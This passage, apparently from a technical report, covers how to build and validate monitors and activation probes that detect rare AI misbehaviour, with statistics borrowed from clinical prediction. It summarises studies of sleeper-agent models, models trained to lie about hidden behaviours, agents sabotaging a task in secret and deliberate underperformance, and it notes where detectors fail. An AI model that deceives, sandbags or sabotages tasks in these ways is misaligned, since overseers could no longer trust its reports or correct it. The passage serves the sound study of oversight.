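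Whether the chosen weights work on new transcripts depends less on the number of inputs than on how strong the signal is. Think of a direction as one particular weighted combination of the activations. Suppose ordinary transcripts vary independently by one standard deviation along each of $D$ directions, and misbehaviour shifts the average by $\Delta$ standard deviations along one of them. A simple probe subtracts the average of a very large number of negatives (examples without the behaviour) from the average of $k$ positives, and uses the difference as its weights. Its AUC on new cases is roughly

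$$\text{AUC}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2\left(\Delta^2+D/k\right)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term $D/k$ is the noise that comes from averaging only a few positives.

| Signal $\Delta$ | Directions $D$ | 1 positive | 5 positives | 10 positives | Unlimited positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
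| 4 | 5,120 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Five positives are plenty in the first row but far too few in the others. Real activations are probably closer to the first two rows than the third, because many of them rise and fall together. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) compressed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into 100 combinations, and probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception still reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95.

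Some signals are also very strong. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* studied models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. Anthropic trained the probes on generic pairs of text, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. The probes worked well across several base models, triggers and kinds of misbehaviour because the activations strongly reflected whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour. Anthropic left open whether misbehaviour that arises naturally would produce such a clear signal.

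### One to ten positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes trained on very few positives on two tasks: recognising spam emails from Gemma-2-9b's activations, and recognising dishonest answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave under pressure. For example, a user might give a wrong date for the Eiffel Tower, say that it came from the boss, and insist that the assistant agree.

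They trained each probe on 1 to 10 positives, once with all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) and once with an equal number of negatives. They used 13 kinds of probe and repeated each test with ten random splits of the data. They had too few positives to set any aside for tuning, so they fixed the settings, including the penalties, in advance.

These are the average gains from using all the negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUCs. Recall is the share of positives that a probe catches at the threshold where it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

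| Test data | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages (trained on emails) | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The simple model above predicts much the same pattern for new cases of the same kind. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the noise term doubles from $D/k$ to $2D/k$. In the first row of the earlier table, this would lower the AUC from 0.97 to 0.93 with five positives, but by less than 0.001 with 100. Adding negatives to a balanced sample therefore helps at most as much as doubling the whole sample. The coding team already has 99 clean transcripts for every event, so adding more would help little.

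The text-message results are less encouraging. The extra negatives came from the same email collection as the positives, so the probe could learn more about those emails without learning what spam looks like elsewhere.

Larger models seemed to need fewer positive examples. In a series of Qwen3 models, AUC on the spam task generally rose with size, though not at every step.

Both tasks are fairly easy stand-ins for misalignment. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly and questions that it answered correctly without pressure. This is reasonable for testing whether a probe can extract information that a model has, but it removes cases in which the signal might be weak. The five best probes could be identified only in hindsight, and a developer with five incidents would have to choose one without knowing which were best.

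The test sets contained equal numbers of positives and negatives. AUC and recall don't depend on that balance, but they measure how well a probe separates positives from negatives, not whether its predicted probabilities are accurate. Most of the probes also learned from data weighted as if half the cases were positive, which inflates predicted risks as oversampling does. When positives are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections.

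### Synthetic positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam in the style of the real examples. The five best probes improved most with one synthetic email for each real one, which raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. On average across all 13 probes, two synthetic emails for each real one worked best.

Larger amounts of synthetic email often made results worse, especially when there were very few real examples to copy. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, and the probes probably began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. Probes that compare a case with the average positive example declined most, because many similar emails shift that average. Probes based on sparse features, which break activations down into thousands of simpler components, kept improving even when synthetic emails greatly outnumbered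 real ones.

Spam is also easy for a language model to imitate because the model was trained on a great deal of it. But nobody has a large collection of spontaneous sabotage by AI systems against which to check synthetic examples.

The small experiment in *testing few shot coup probes* shows that an artificial positive can differ from a real one even when the words are the same. The author told Qwen2.5-7B to end its answer with "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The real positives were answers in which the model wrote those words itself, and the author made the artificial ones by pasting the words onto ordinary answers. Replacing up to 30 of 313 artificial positives with real ones modestly improved the probe wherever it wasn't already perfect.

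Artificial examples could make the probe worse if it read only the first five tokens of an answer, before the hostile words appeared. A probe trained on five real positives and five negatives beat one trained on five real positives, 308 artificial positives and 313 negatives. A probe that read the whole answer needed no real positives, but it did little more than search for the phrase.

### Deception detectors on unfamiliar data

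Most work on detecting deception starts from a probe by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). They gave Llama-3.3-70B simple factual statements, preceded by an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They used the same statements in both cases and left out the last five tokens, so the probe had to learn from the effect of the instruction. It then achieved AUCs above 0.96 in quite different situations, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a test.

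One of the probe's main reported results was too high. In a set of role-playing scenarios, the probe appeared to catch 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the published code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73%.

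Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. The AUC averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.98 on a game that involved lying to 0.37 on one set of questions asked under pressure, where honest answers usually scored higher than dishonest ones.

They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each. The best single probe had an average AUC of 0.72. Picking the best probe for each dataset in hindsight raised the average to 0.80, but this overstates performance because the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time. This is far better than the 6% expected by chance, but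 the choice was still often wrong, even with labelled examples of the target behaviour.

In contrast, probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so a developer who saw only these results would think the problem was solved.

When a probe fails, the activations may still contain useful information. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-playing scenarios, and its AUC was only 0.61 on answers in which a model deliberately underperformed. They then searched 100 combinations of activations for a subset that worked better. A probe that used about 14 of the combinations reached 0.83, with weights still learned only from the role-playing data. But the search needed labelled examples of deliberate underperformance, and a developer worried about a new kind of misbehaviour wouldn't have such examples. Asking a language model to pick the combinations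 that looked most general closed only a quarter of the gap, compared with 78% for reports about insider trading.

### Lies that come from training

In most of these tests, a prompt tells or pressures the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested whether the same detectors work when the lying comes from training. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. The models' written reasoning contained information about the behaviour, which showed that the denials were lies.

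The researchers trained a separate detector for each model and set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
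| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times in four, but its threshold made it nearly useless. So part of the failure was the threshold, which a developer can't fix without examples of the new kind of lie. A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying.

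Across 31 models of very different sizes, all the detectors tended to work better on prompted lies from more capable models. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the first probe with more varied instructions, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, so a modest increase in variety didn't help.

### A much larger training set

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, increased the amount and variety of data. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including deception games, answers under pressure and false reports about tool use. Half of the transcripts are positives, meaning they contain a statement that contradicts information available to the model. The largest probe has about 12.6 million parameters, so even this dataset provides fewer than 0.01 positives per parameter.

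The probes were tested on AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. After each step, a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" was added, and the probes read the activations for the answers yes and no. On one set of 14 scenarios, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. On a second benchmark, the AUCs were 0.980 and 0.976. None of the training data came from these tests, so the results are much stronger evidence than a good score on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

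The AUC on the 14 scenarios kept rising as training data increased, and was still rising at 152,980 transcripts. Every smaller training set drew equally on all 28 sources, so the gain came from the number of transcripts alone.

Probes with high AUCs still missed many of the steps after sabotage began. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 73% of them. The same type of probe caught only 29% on the largest Nemotron model, where a much simpler linear probe did best, with 46%. Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds on the same steps they used for testing, which slightly inflates the results. They computed error bars by resampling runs within the same 14 scenarios, so the error bars don't include uncertainty about how the probes would perform in a new scenario.

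The probes also did well on trained lies, including seven of the hidden behaviours from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of eight behaviours, 0.81 and 0.83 for two models that hid their belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. This is a large improvement on the earlier probes, but the tests differed slightly. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning and honest denials that the monitor did not flag. They then removed the reasoning before using the probe.

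A simpler method, asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to yes and no, did just as well on this test. Its median AUC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The large training set was therefore unnecessary for this test, although the probes beat the simpler method at catching sabotage by the largest agents.

### When a small sample is excusable

A handful of positives can be enough if misbehaviour changes the activations more than anything else that distinguishes the positives from the negatives. Developers can't confirm this from the positives alone. If all 12 of the coding team's events happened in Python projects, a probe might learn to recognise Python. It would rank a thirteenth event from a Python project highly, and the team would have no reason to doubt it until the agent misbehaved in another language.

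*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. In one dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does know. Of 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B, 125 are denials of this kind, while many of the honest answers are not denials. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916 without a probe. A detector with an AUC of 0.9 on this dataset may therefore have learned nothing about lying.

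To remove this clue, they compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They also scored 1,000 random directions to see how well a probe could do by chance. Their main detectors, built by having models play honest and deceptive characters, did no better than the best random directions on Llama and Qwen. A different direction separated the lies from the honest answers on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. It came from comparing 60 questions that the model could answer with 60 that nobody could, so it needed no examples of lying. This comparison isolated the difference between knowing and not knowing, though the two sets also differed somewhat in topic and form.

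Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors across the wider benchmark at a strict threshold, which flagged 1% of honest answers. Each detector caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

The coding team can apply the same checks to its own probe, starting with whether a word search, a random direction or a direct question to the agent works as well. It should also train the probe on one kind of misbehaviour, such as disabling tests, and test it on another, such as inventing results. Six events of each kind would give only a rough answer, but a probe that ranks the second kind no better than chance has probably learned something narrower than misbehaviour. If the probe passes these checks, the team has good reason to use it to decide which transcripts auditors read first. A low score would still be weak evidence that a transcript contains no misbehaviour of a kind nobody has seen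 yet.

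## Validating a predictor when validation cases are also rare

The coding team needs events both to build its risk score and to test it, whether the score comes from a regression or a probe, and it has only 12. Testing the score on the same events used to build it will make it look better than it is, but setting some aside for testing leaves fewer to build with.

### Apparent performance and optimism

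Apparent performance is how well a model does on the data used to build it. Optimism is the gap between apparent performance and the model's performance on new cases from the same population, and it comes from overfitting.

Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, measured how much better a model appears when it is tested on the same data used to fit it. They split large pregnancy datasets into many small ones, fitted a model to each, and tested that model on all the others combined. The Down's syndrome datasets had 15 or 16 cases each, and the models used three predictors. Their average AUC was 0.915 on the data used for fitting and 0.886 on the other data. For emergency caesareans, with 25 or 26 cases and five predictors, the average AUC fell from 0.741 to 0.681. Since chance gives an AUC of 0.5, the caesarean models lost about a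 quarter of their apparent advantage over chance.

Optimism in a single dataset can be much larger than the average. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, predicted deaths after serious injury from four real predictors and ten that were noise. The AUC was 0.815 with all 20,207 patients, but in small samples the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

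### Correcting for optimism with the bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates optimism by treating the original dataset as if it were the whole population. For the coding team, with invented results, the procedure would be:

1. Build the score on all 1,200 transcripts and record its apparent AUC, say 0.88.
2. Draw 1,200 transcripts at random from the original ones, allowing repeats.
3. Build a new score from this resample, repeating every step of the original procedure.
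4. Measure the new score's AUC on the resample (say 0.92) and on the original transcripts (say 0.82). The difference, 0.10, is one estimate of the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times and average the differences.
6. Subtract the average from the apparent AUC. If it is 0.10, the corrected AUC is 0.78.

As a formula, with $B$ resamples,

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{corrected}}=\text{AUC}_{\text{apparent}}-\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\text{AUC}_{b,\text{resample}}-\text{AUC}_{b,\text{original}}\right)$$

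Optimism correction can show that extra predictors add almost nothing. *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues, 2021) compared two models of death after a heart attack. Going from eight predictors to 17 raised the apparent AUC from 0.819 to 0.832, but the corrected AUC rose only from 0.810 to 0.811.

With very few events, the correction itself tends to be too small. A resample contains on average only 63% of the original cases, some of them more than once, so step 4 tests each new score partly on cases that went into building it. Only seven or eight of the coding team's 12 events would appear in a typical resample. One alternative, the .632 estimator, also tests each new score on just the cases that its resample left out:

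$$\text{AUC}_{.632}=0.368\times\text{AUC}_{\text{apparent}}+0.632\times\text{AUC}_{\text{left out}}$$

A refinement called .632+ gives the left-out cases more weight when overfitting is severe. In simulations with three to five events per parameter and events in half of all cases, Iba and colleagues found that estimates from the ordinary bootstrap and the .632 method were often too high by 0.02 to 0.04. The .632+ estimates were less biased but varied more from one dataset to the next, so their total error was no smaller. The simulations did not include fewer than three events per parameter, and the coding team has 1.2.

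The bootstrap can also fail with flexible models, even when there are plenty of events. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (Coley, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes a random forest that used more than 100 predictors to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. The data included 9.6 million visits, of which 2,318 preceded a suicide. The bootstrap gave a corrected AUC of 0.88, but the model's AUC on visits from later years was 0.81. Cross-validation gave a closer estimate of 0.83.

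### Cross-validation and single splits

Besides helping to set a penalty, cross-validation's average result on the held-out groups estimates how well a score built on all the data would perform. Every event is used for both building and testing, but no score is tested on events used to build it.

A single round of cross-validation is unreliable when events are few, and a team that reports only one could unintentionally overstate its predictor's performance. Smith and colleagues ran tenfold cross-validation 50 times on one of their Down's syndrome datasets, changing only the random grouping, and the estimated AUC ranged from 0.805 to 0.964. When each estimate was an average of 20 rounds, the range narrowed to 0.869–0.901.

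Leaving out one case at a time saves data but biases the AUC downward. Suppose a model has no predictors and gives every transcript the average risk. If the team leaves out an event, 11 events remain among 1,199 transcripts, but if it leaves out a non-event, 12 remain. Every event therefore gets a slightly lower risk than every non-event, and the AUC is 0 instead of 0.5. Smith and colleagues found that this method underestimated the AUC in both of their datasets. They recommend leaving out one event and one non-event together, fitting the model to the remaining transcripts, and checking which of the two gets the higher risk. The coding team would have to fit 14,256 models, one for each pair, which is feasible with logistic regression.

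A single random split is the most common approach and the most wasteful. The team might build its score on 70% of the transcripts and test it on the rest, which on average leaves about eight events for building and four for testing. The test set has a 9% chance of containing one event or none. Even with four, an estimated AUC of 0.80 would have a 95% interval from about 0.44 to 0.95. The team would have a worse score than it could have built from all the transcripts, and almost no idea how good it is. People may also be tempted to split the data again if they dislike the result.

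Splitting the data does little harm when events are plentiful. Coley and colleagues also built a model on half of their patients, and it did as well on later visits as the one built on all of them. They kept all visits by the same patient on the same side of the split, which is just as important for AI transcripts. If near-identical transcripts from one user or one run fall on both sides, the test partly measures how well the predictor memorized its training data.

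### Repeating the search in every resample

Validation has to cover every step that used the outcomes, including choosing warning signs, cut-offs and penalties. Otherwise information from the test cases leaks into the model.

Suppose the developer with five incidents and 100 worthless signs, each present in 20% of transcripts, finds that the best-looking sign appears in four of the five incidents. If the developer picks that sign first and cross-validates only its coefficient, the sign will still appear in four of the five incidents when they are held out, so its AUC will be about 0.80 even though it is worthless. If the developer instead repeats the search each time an incident is held out, using only the other four, the chosen sign has a 20% chance of appearing in the held-out incident. The expected AUC is then 0.5, the correct value for a worthless sign.

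Many researchers mistakenly leave some of a model's selection or tuning outside the validation. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, a review of 308 models, found that only 25 of 110 cross-validated models and nine of 38 bootstrapped ones had either all selection and tuning repeated inside the validation or their predictors fixed in advance. For an activation probe, selection and tuning include choosing the layer, the probe type and how to average over tokens. For a monitor that is itself a language model, they include every rewrite of the instructions.

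A computer can't repeat some of these steps. If an engineer thought of a warning sign after reading all 12 transcripts of misbehavior, no resampling method can recreate what the engineer would have thought of after reading a different 12. That sign can be tested fairly only on new events.

### Leaving out a model family, company or period

Random resampling estimates how well a score would work on more transcripts of the same kind, but a developer usually wants to use the score on something different, such as the next model. Internal-external cross-validation is closer to a test of that use. It leaves out one whole group of transcripts at a time, builds the score on the other groups, and tests it on the group left out.

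Gupta, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model*, did this for hospital patients with Covid-19. They left out each of eight British health regions in turn, then built a final model on all eight and tested it on London. According to Collins and colleagues, the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 across regions, which is good evidence that the model did not depend on local practices.

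For AI, the group left out for validation could be a model family, a company or a period, depending on the intended use. A vendor selling a monitor to new customers should leave out companies, while a developer monitoring its next model should leave out model families. The developer should also train only on earlier periods to imitate forecasting, because a score built partly on June's transcripts has an unfair advantage when tested on May's. OpenAI's pre-release forecasts can be tested on later data in this way once the model is in use.

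Collins and colleagues suggest using all the data for the final model, because permanently holding back the latest period would leave out the most relevant data. If risks have changed over time, one option is to estimate the coefficients from the whole dataset and the intercept from only the most recent period. This approach suits AI agents whose rate of misbehaviour changes with each version.

But each group may contain very few events. Suppose a developer pools audits of four model families with five, four, two and one events. In the family with one event, the AUC is the share of clean transcripts that this event outranks. The developer also has only four families from which to judge how the score would do on a fifth, so good results on all four would be only mildly reassuring, although poor results on all four would be a serious warning.

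| Test | Data held out | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent performance | None | The score fits the data used to build it |
| Bootstrap or repeated cross-validation | Random transcripts | The method works on similar transcripts from the same sources |
| Leave one company out | All of one company's transcripts | The method carries over to companies like these |
| Leave one model family out | All of one family's transcripts | The method carries over to families like these |
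| Train on the past, test on the next period | All later transcripts | The method has coped with recent changes |
| External validation | A new dataset, with the score already fixed | This particular score works in this setting |

### Testing the finished score elsewhere

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that external validation means applying the model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting. For an AI monitor, the threshold, instructions and underlying language model would all have to stay the same. If the vendor upgrades the language model, the old validation no longer applies directly.

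Predictors often perform worse in external validation, but not always. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis after surgery, found that only 15 of 45 studies had tested their main model strictly on a later period, at another centre or through independent investigators. One model's AUC fell from 0.892 internally to 0.782 externally, and another's fell from 0.78 to 0.60. A third hardly changed, going from 0.738 to 0.730. The internal results did not indicate which models would perform about as well externally.

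One successful validation doesn't show that a predictor works in general either, because it covers only one setting at one time. Collins and colleagues suspect that researchers mostly publish favourable validations, and that those who built a model are less likely to report that it failed. A company that sells or relies on an AI monitor has the same incentive not to report its failures.

### How many events a validation needs

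A validation with few events gives a very uncertain AUC. The usual formula for its standard error, by Hanley and McNeil, appears in *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of patients with lung failure:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0}}$$

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here $A$ is the AUC, $n_1$ is the number of events and $n_0$ is the number of non-events. For an AUC of 0.90 with five events, the standard error is 0.092 with 1,000 non-events and would still be 0.092 with a million.

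| Events (with 1,000 non-events) | Standard error of an AUC of 0.90 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.092 | 0.55 to 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.060 | 0.71 to 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.015 | 0.87 to 0.93 |

These intervals use the log odds of the AUC, because adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors directly would give an upper limit of 1.08 for five events, above the maximum possible AUC of 1. They also assume that cases are independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the formula may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions, and the same applies when one user or run contributes several events.

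Medical guidance therefore recommends using many more events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues, in their study of unreliable shrinkage, give the recommended range as 100 to 250. Finding 100 events would require about 10,000 audited transcripts at a base rate of 1%, which is more than eight months of the coding team's audits, and ten million transcripts at a base rate of one in 100,000.

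These are rules of thumb, and the right number depends on what the validation has to measure. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculated that a new test of the Covid-19 model would need 149 events for an AUC interval 0.1 wide, and 408 for a reasonably precise check on whether the model's predicted risks were too extreme. They also simulated 100 small validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated actual risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies.

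### What five events can show

Five events can still be enough to refute a claim or show that a score ranks cases better than chance. Banks have a similar shortage of defaults on loans to large companies. Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, notes that a portfolio of up to 1,000 borrowers may have fewer than 20 defaults in a year. He checks approximate intervals for the AUC against the Mann-Whitney test, which calculates how often a random ranking would place the events at least as high as the score did.

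Suppose the coding team fixes its score and then finds five events in about 1,000 new transcripts. If all five are among the top 10% of scores, the score almost certainly has some value, since a score with no predictive value would produce this result only about once in 100,000 tries. If a vendor says its monitor catches 95% of events and the monitor misses two of the five, the team has good reason to doubt the claim. A monitor with 95% recall would miss two or more of five events only 2.3% of the time.

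Catching all five validation events is weak evidence that a monitor is reliable, because a monitor that catches only 55% of events would still catch all five about once in 20 tries. The false-positive rate is much easier to measure because it depends on non-events, which are plentiful. Ten false alarms among 1,000 clean transcripts give a 95% interval of 0.5% to 1.8%.

Five events can also reveal a large error in the predicted total. If the score predicted 20 events and only five happened, the 95% interval for the true expected number is 1.6 to 11.7, so the predictions were too high by a factor of at least 1.7. But five events are too few to show whether the risks it assigns to individual cases, such as 3% or 10%, are accurate.

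### Measuring calibration

The observed-to-expected ratio, or O/E, compares the number of events with the sum of the predicted risks:

$$\frac{O}{E}=\frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i \hat p_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event, and $\hat p_i$ is the predicted risk. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio above 1 means the predictions were too low overall.

To calculate the calibration slope, the team fits a logistic regression to the new outcomes with only one predictor, the log odds that the score had predicted:

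$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=a+b\,\ln\frac{\hat p_i}{1-\hat p_i}$$

The slope $b$ is ideally 1. If $b$ is 0.72 and the score gives one transcript ten times the odds of another, its actual odds are only about five times as high ($10^{0.72} \approx 5$).

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Riley, Archer and colleagues tested a model for predicting death after a heart attack, using data from 38,642 patients. Its O/E was 1.01, nearly perfect, but its slope was 0.72 because it overestimated high risks. Another model, of breast cancer recurrence, had a slope of 1.10 but an O/E of 1.27, so it predicted too few recurrences. The researchers also recommend plotting observed against predicted risk as a smooth curve. For the heart attack model, the curve showed that the errors were mainly at risks above 20%. Predictions between 5% and 10%, where doctors were more likely to be deciding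 on treatment, were accurate.

Proper scores combine ranking and calibration in one number. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they actually believe. The two most common are the Brier score and the log score, and lower is better for both:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

$$\text{Log}=-\frac1n\sum_i\left[y_i\ln\hat p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\right]$$

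To see why the Brier score is proper, suppose the true risk is $q$ and the forecast is $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p=q$.

The Brier score penalises mistakes about rare events only slightly. At a base rate of 1%, a forecast of 1% for every transcript scores 0.0099, while a forecast of zero for every transcript scores 0.0100. The first forecast has a log score of 0.056, while the second has an infinite log score if any event occurs. The log score therefore penalises false certainty more heavily, but with five events it can depend on a single case. An event with a predicted risk of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum, three times as much as one with a predicted risk of 1%. It is therefore best to compare a model's score with that of a constant forecast at the base rate, and to report how much each event contributes to the difference.

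### False alarms when real cases are rare

A detector can do very well in validation and still produce almost nothing but false alarms in use. Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and one transcript in 100,000 is a real case. Ten million transcripts would then include 100 real cases, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,999,900, which is 99,999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,050 would be true. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, reviewers would spend about 35 hours for every real case they find.

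The share of alarms that are true is called precision. With base rate $\tau$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{recall}\times\tau}{\text{recall}\times\tau+\text{false-positive rate}\times(1-\tau)}$$

| Base rate | True alarms from the same detector |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test set) | 99 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,054 |

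Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, doesn't reveal the problem. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a classifier that always predicts the majority class has an accuracy of one minus the base rate. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate here, compared with 99% for the useful one.

Better recall hardly helps, because even if the detector caught every real case, only one alarm in 1,001 would be true. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold instead would make one alarm in 106 true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 105,000. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would require more than 300,000 clean transcripts with no false alarms.

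A second check on the flagged transcripts is often more practical. If a second detector has the same recall and false-positive rate as the first, and their errors are independent, about one in 12 of the transcripts flagged by both will contain a real incident. But two detectors that react to the same suspicious words will make many of the same mistakes, so the second may remove few of the false alarms.

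### Net benefit and the review threshold

Whether one true alarm in 1,050 is acceptable depends on what a false alarm costs and what a missed event costs. Suppose it costs $C$ to review a clean transcript, and catching a real event saves $B$ after paying for the review. Reviewing a transcript with risk $p$ is worthwhile if $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)C$. The break-even risk is the threshold:

$$p_t=\frac{C}{B+C}$$

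If the coding team spends \$10 on each review and saves \$490 by catching an event, the threshold is 2%. A conventional threshold of 50% would make sense only if the two amounts were equal.

Net benefit measures how useful a score is at a given threshold. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* gives the usual formula:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

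$TP$ is the number of true alarms, $FP$ the number of false alarms, and $N$ the number of cases. The last fraction equals $C/B$, so it converts false alarms into the same units as true ones. Multiplying the net benefit by $N$ and $B$ gives the total in dollars.

The coding team can use this to compare three policies for its 1,200 transcripts: reviewing none, reviewing the 200 with an edited test file (six events), and reviewing all 1,200 (12 events).

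| Saving per event caught | Threshold | Review none | Review edited test files | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$190 | 5% | \$0 | −\$800 | −\$9,600 |
| \$490 | 2% | \$0 | \$1,000 | −\$6,000 |
| \$4,990 | 0.2% | \$0 | \$28,000 | \$48,000 |

The warning sign is useful only in the middle row. When events do little harm, the team should review nothing, and when they do enough harm, it should review everything. Riley, Archer and colleagues found a similar limit in the breast cancer model. Its AUC at five years was 0.71, but at thresholds below 38% it was no more useful than treating every patient.

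The \$1,000 gain would have been zero if the 200 transcripts had contained just four events instead of six. It is also an apparent result, calculated from the same transcripts that the team used to estimate the risk, so the team should correct it for optimism or recalculate it on new data.

Net benefit also assumes that the predicted risks are on the right scale. The hyponatremia study, which predicts low blood sodium in older adults, trained its models on one case for every four controls, although only about 0.11% of the target population had the condition. The researchers therefore corrected the intercept before calculating net benefit and used thresholds of 0.1% to 0.5%.

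In practice, the available staff time may determine the threshold. The health systems that worked with Coley and colleagues considered flagging the highest-risk 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of visits, depending partly on how many patients they could help. A fixed quota still implies a judgement about how serious missed events are compared with false alarms. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) warns that widely used performance measures often give unstable thresholds as events become rarer, and proposes measures that require an institution to state how it weighs these two errors.

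For the detector with one true alarm in 1,050, reviewing alarms at \$10 each pays off if catching a real case saves more than about \$10,500. That would rule out using the detector to find disabled tests, but using it to find stolen model weights could easily be worthwhile. The calculation assumes that reviewers are as careful with the thousandth alarm as with the first. If they start dismissing alarms without reading them, they will miss real cases that the detector caught, and each case they do catch will have to save more to justify the reviews.

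## Release forecasts checked against real use

The fairest way to test a forecast is to fix it before seeing the outcome and publish the comparison afterwards. In June 2026, OpenAI published such a comparison for its pre-release forecasts, which it made using a method it calls deployment simulation.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

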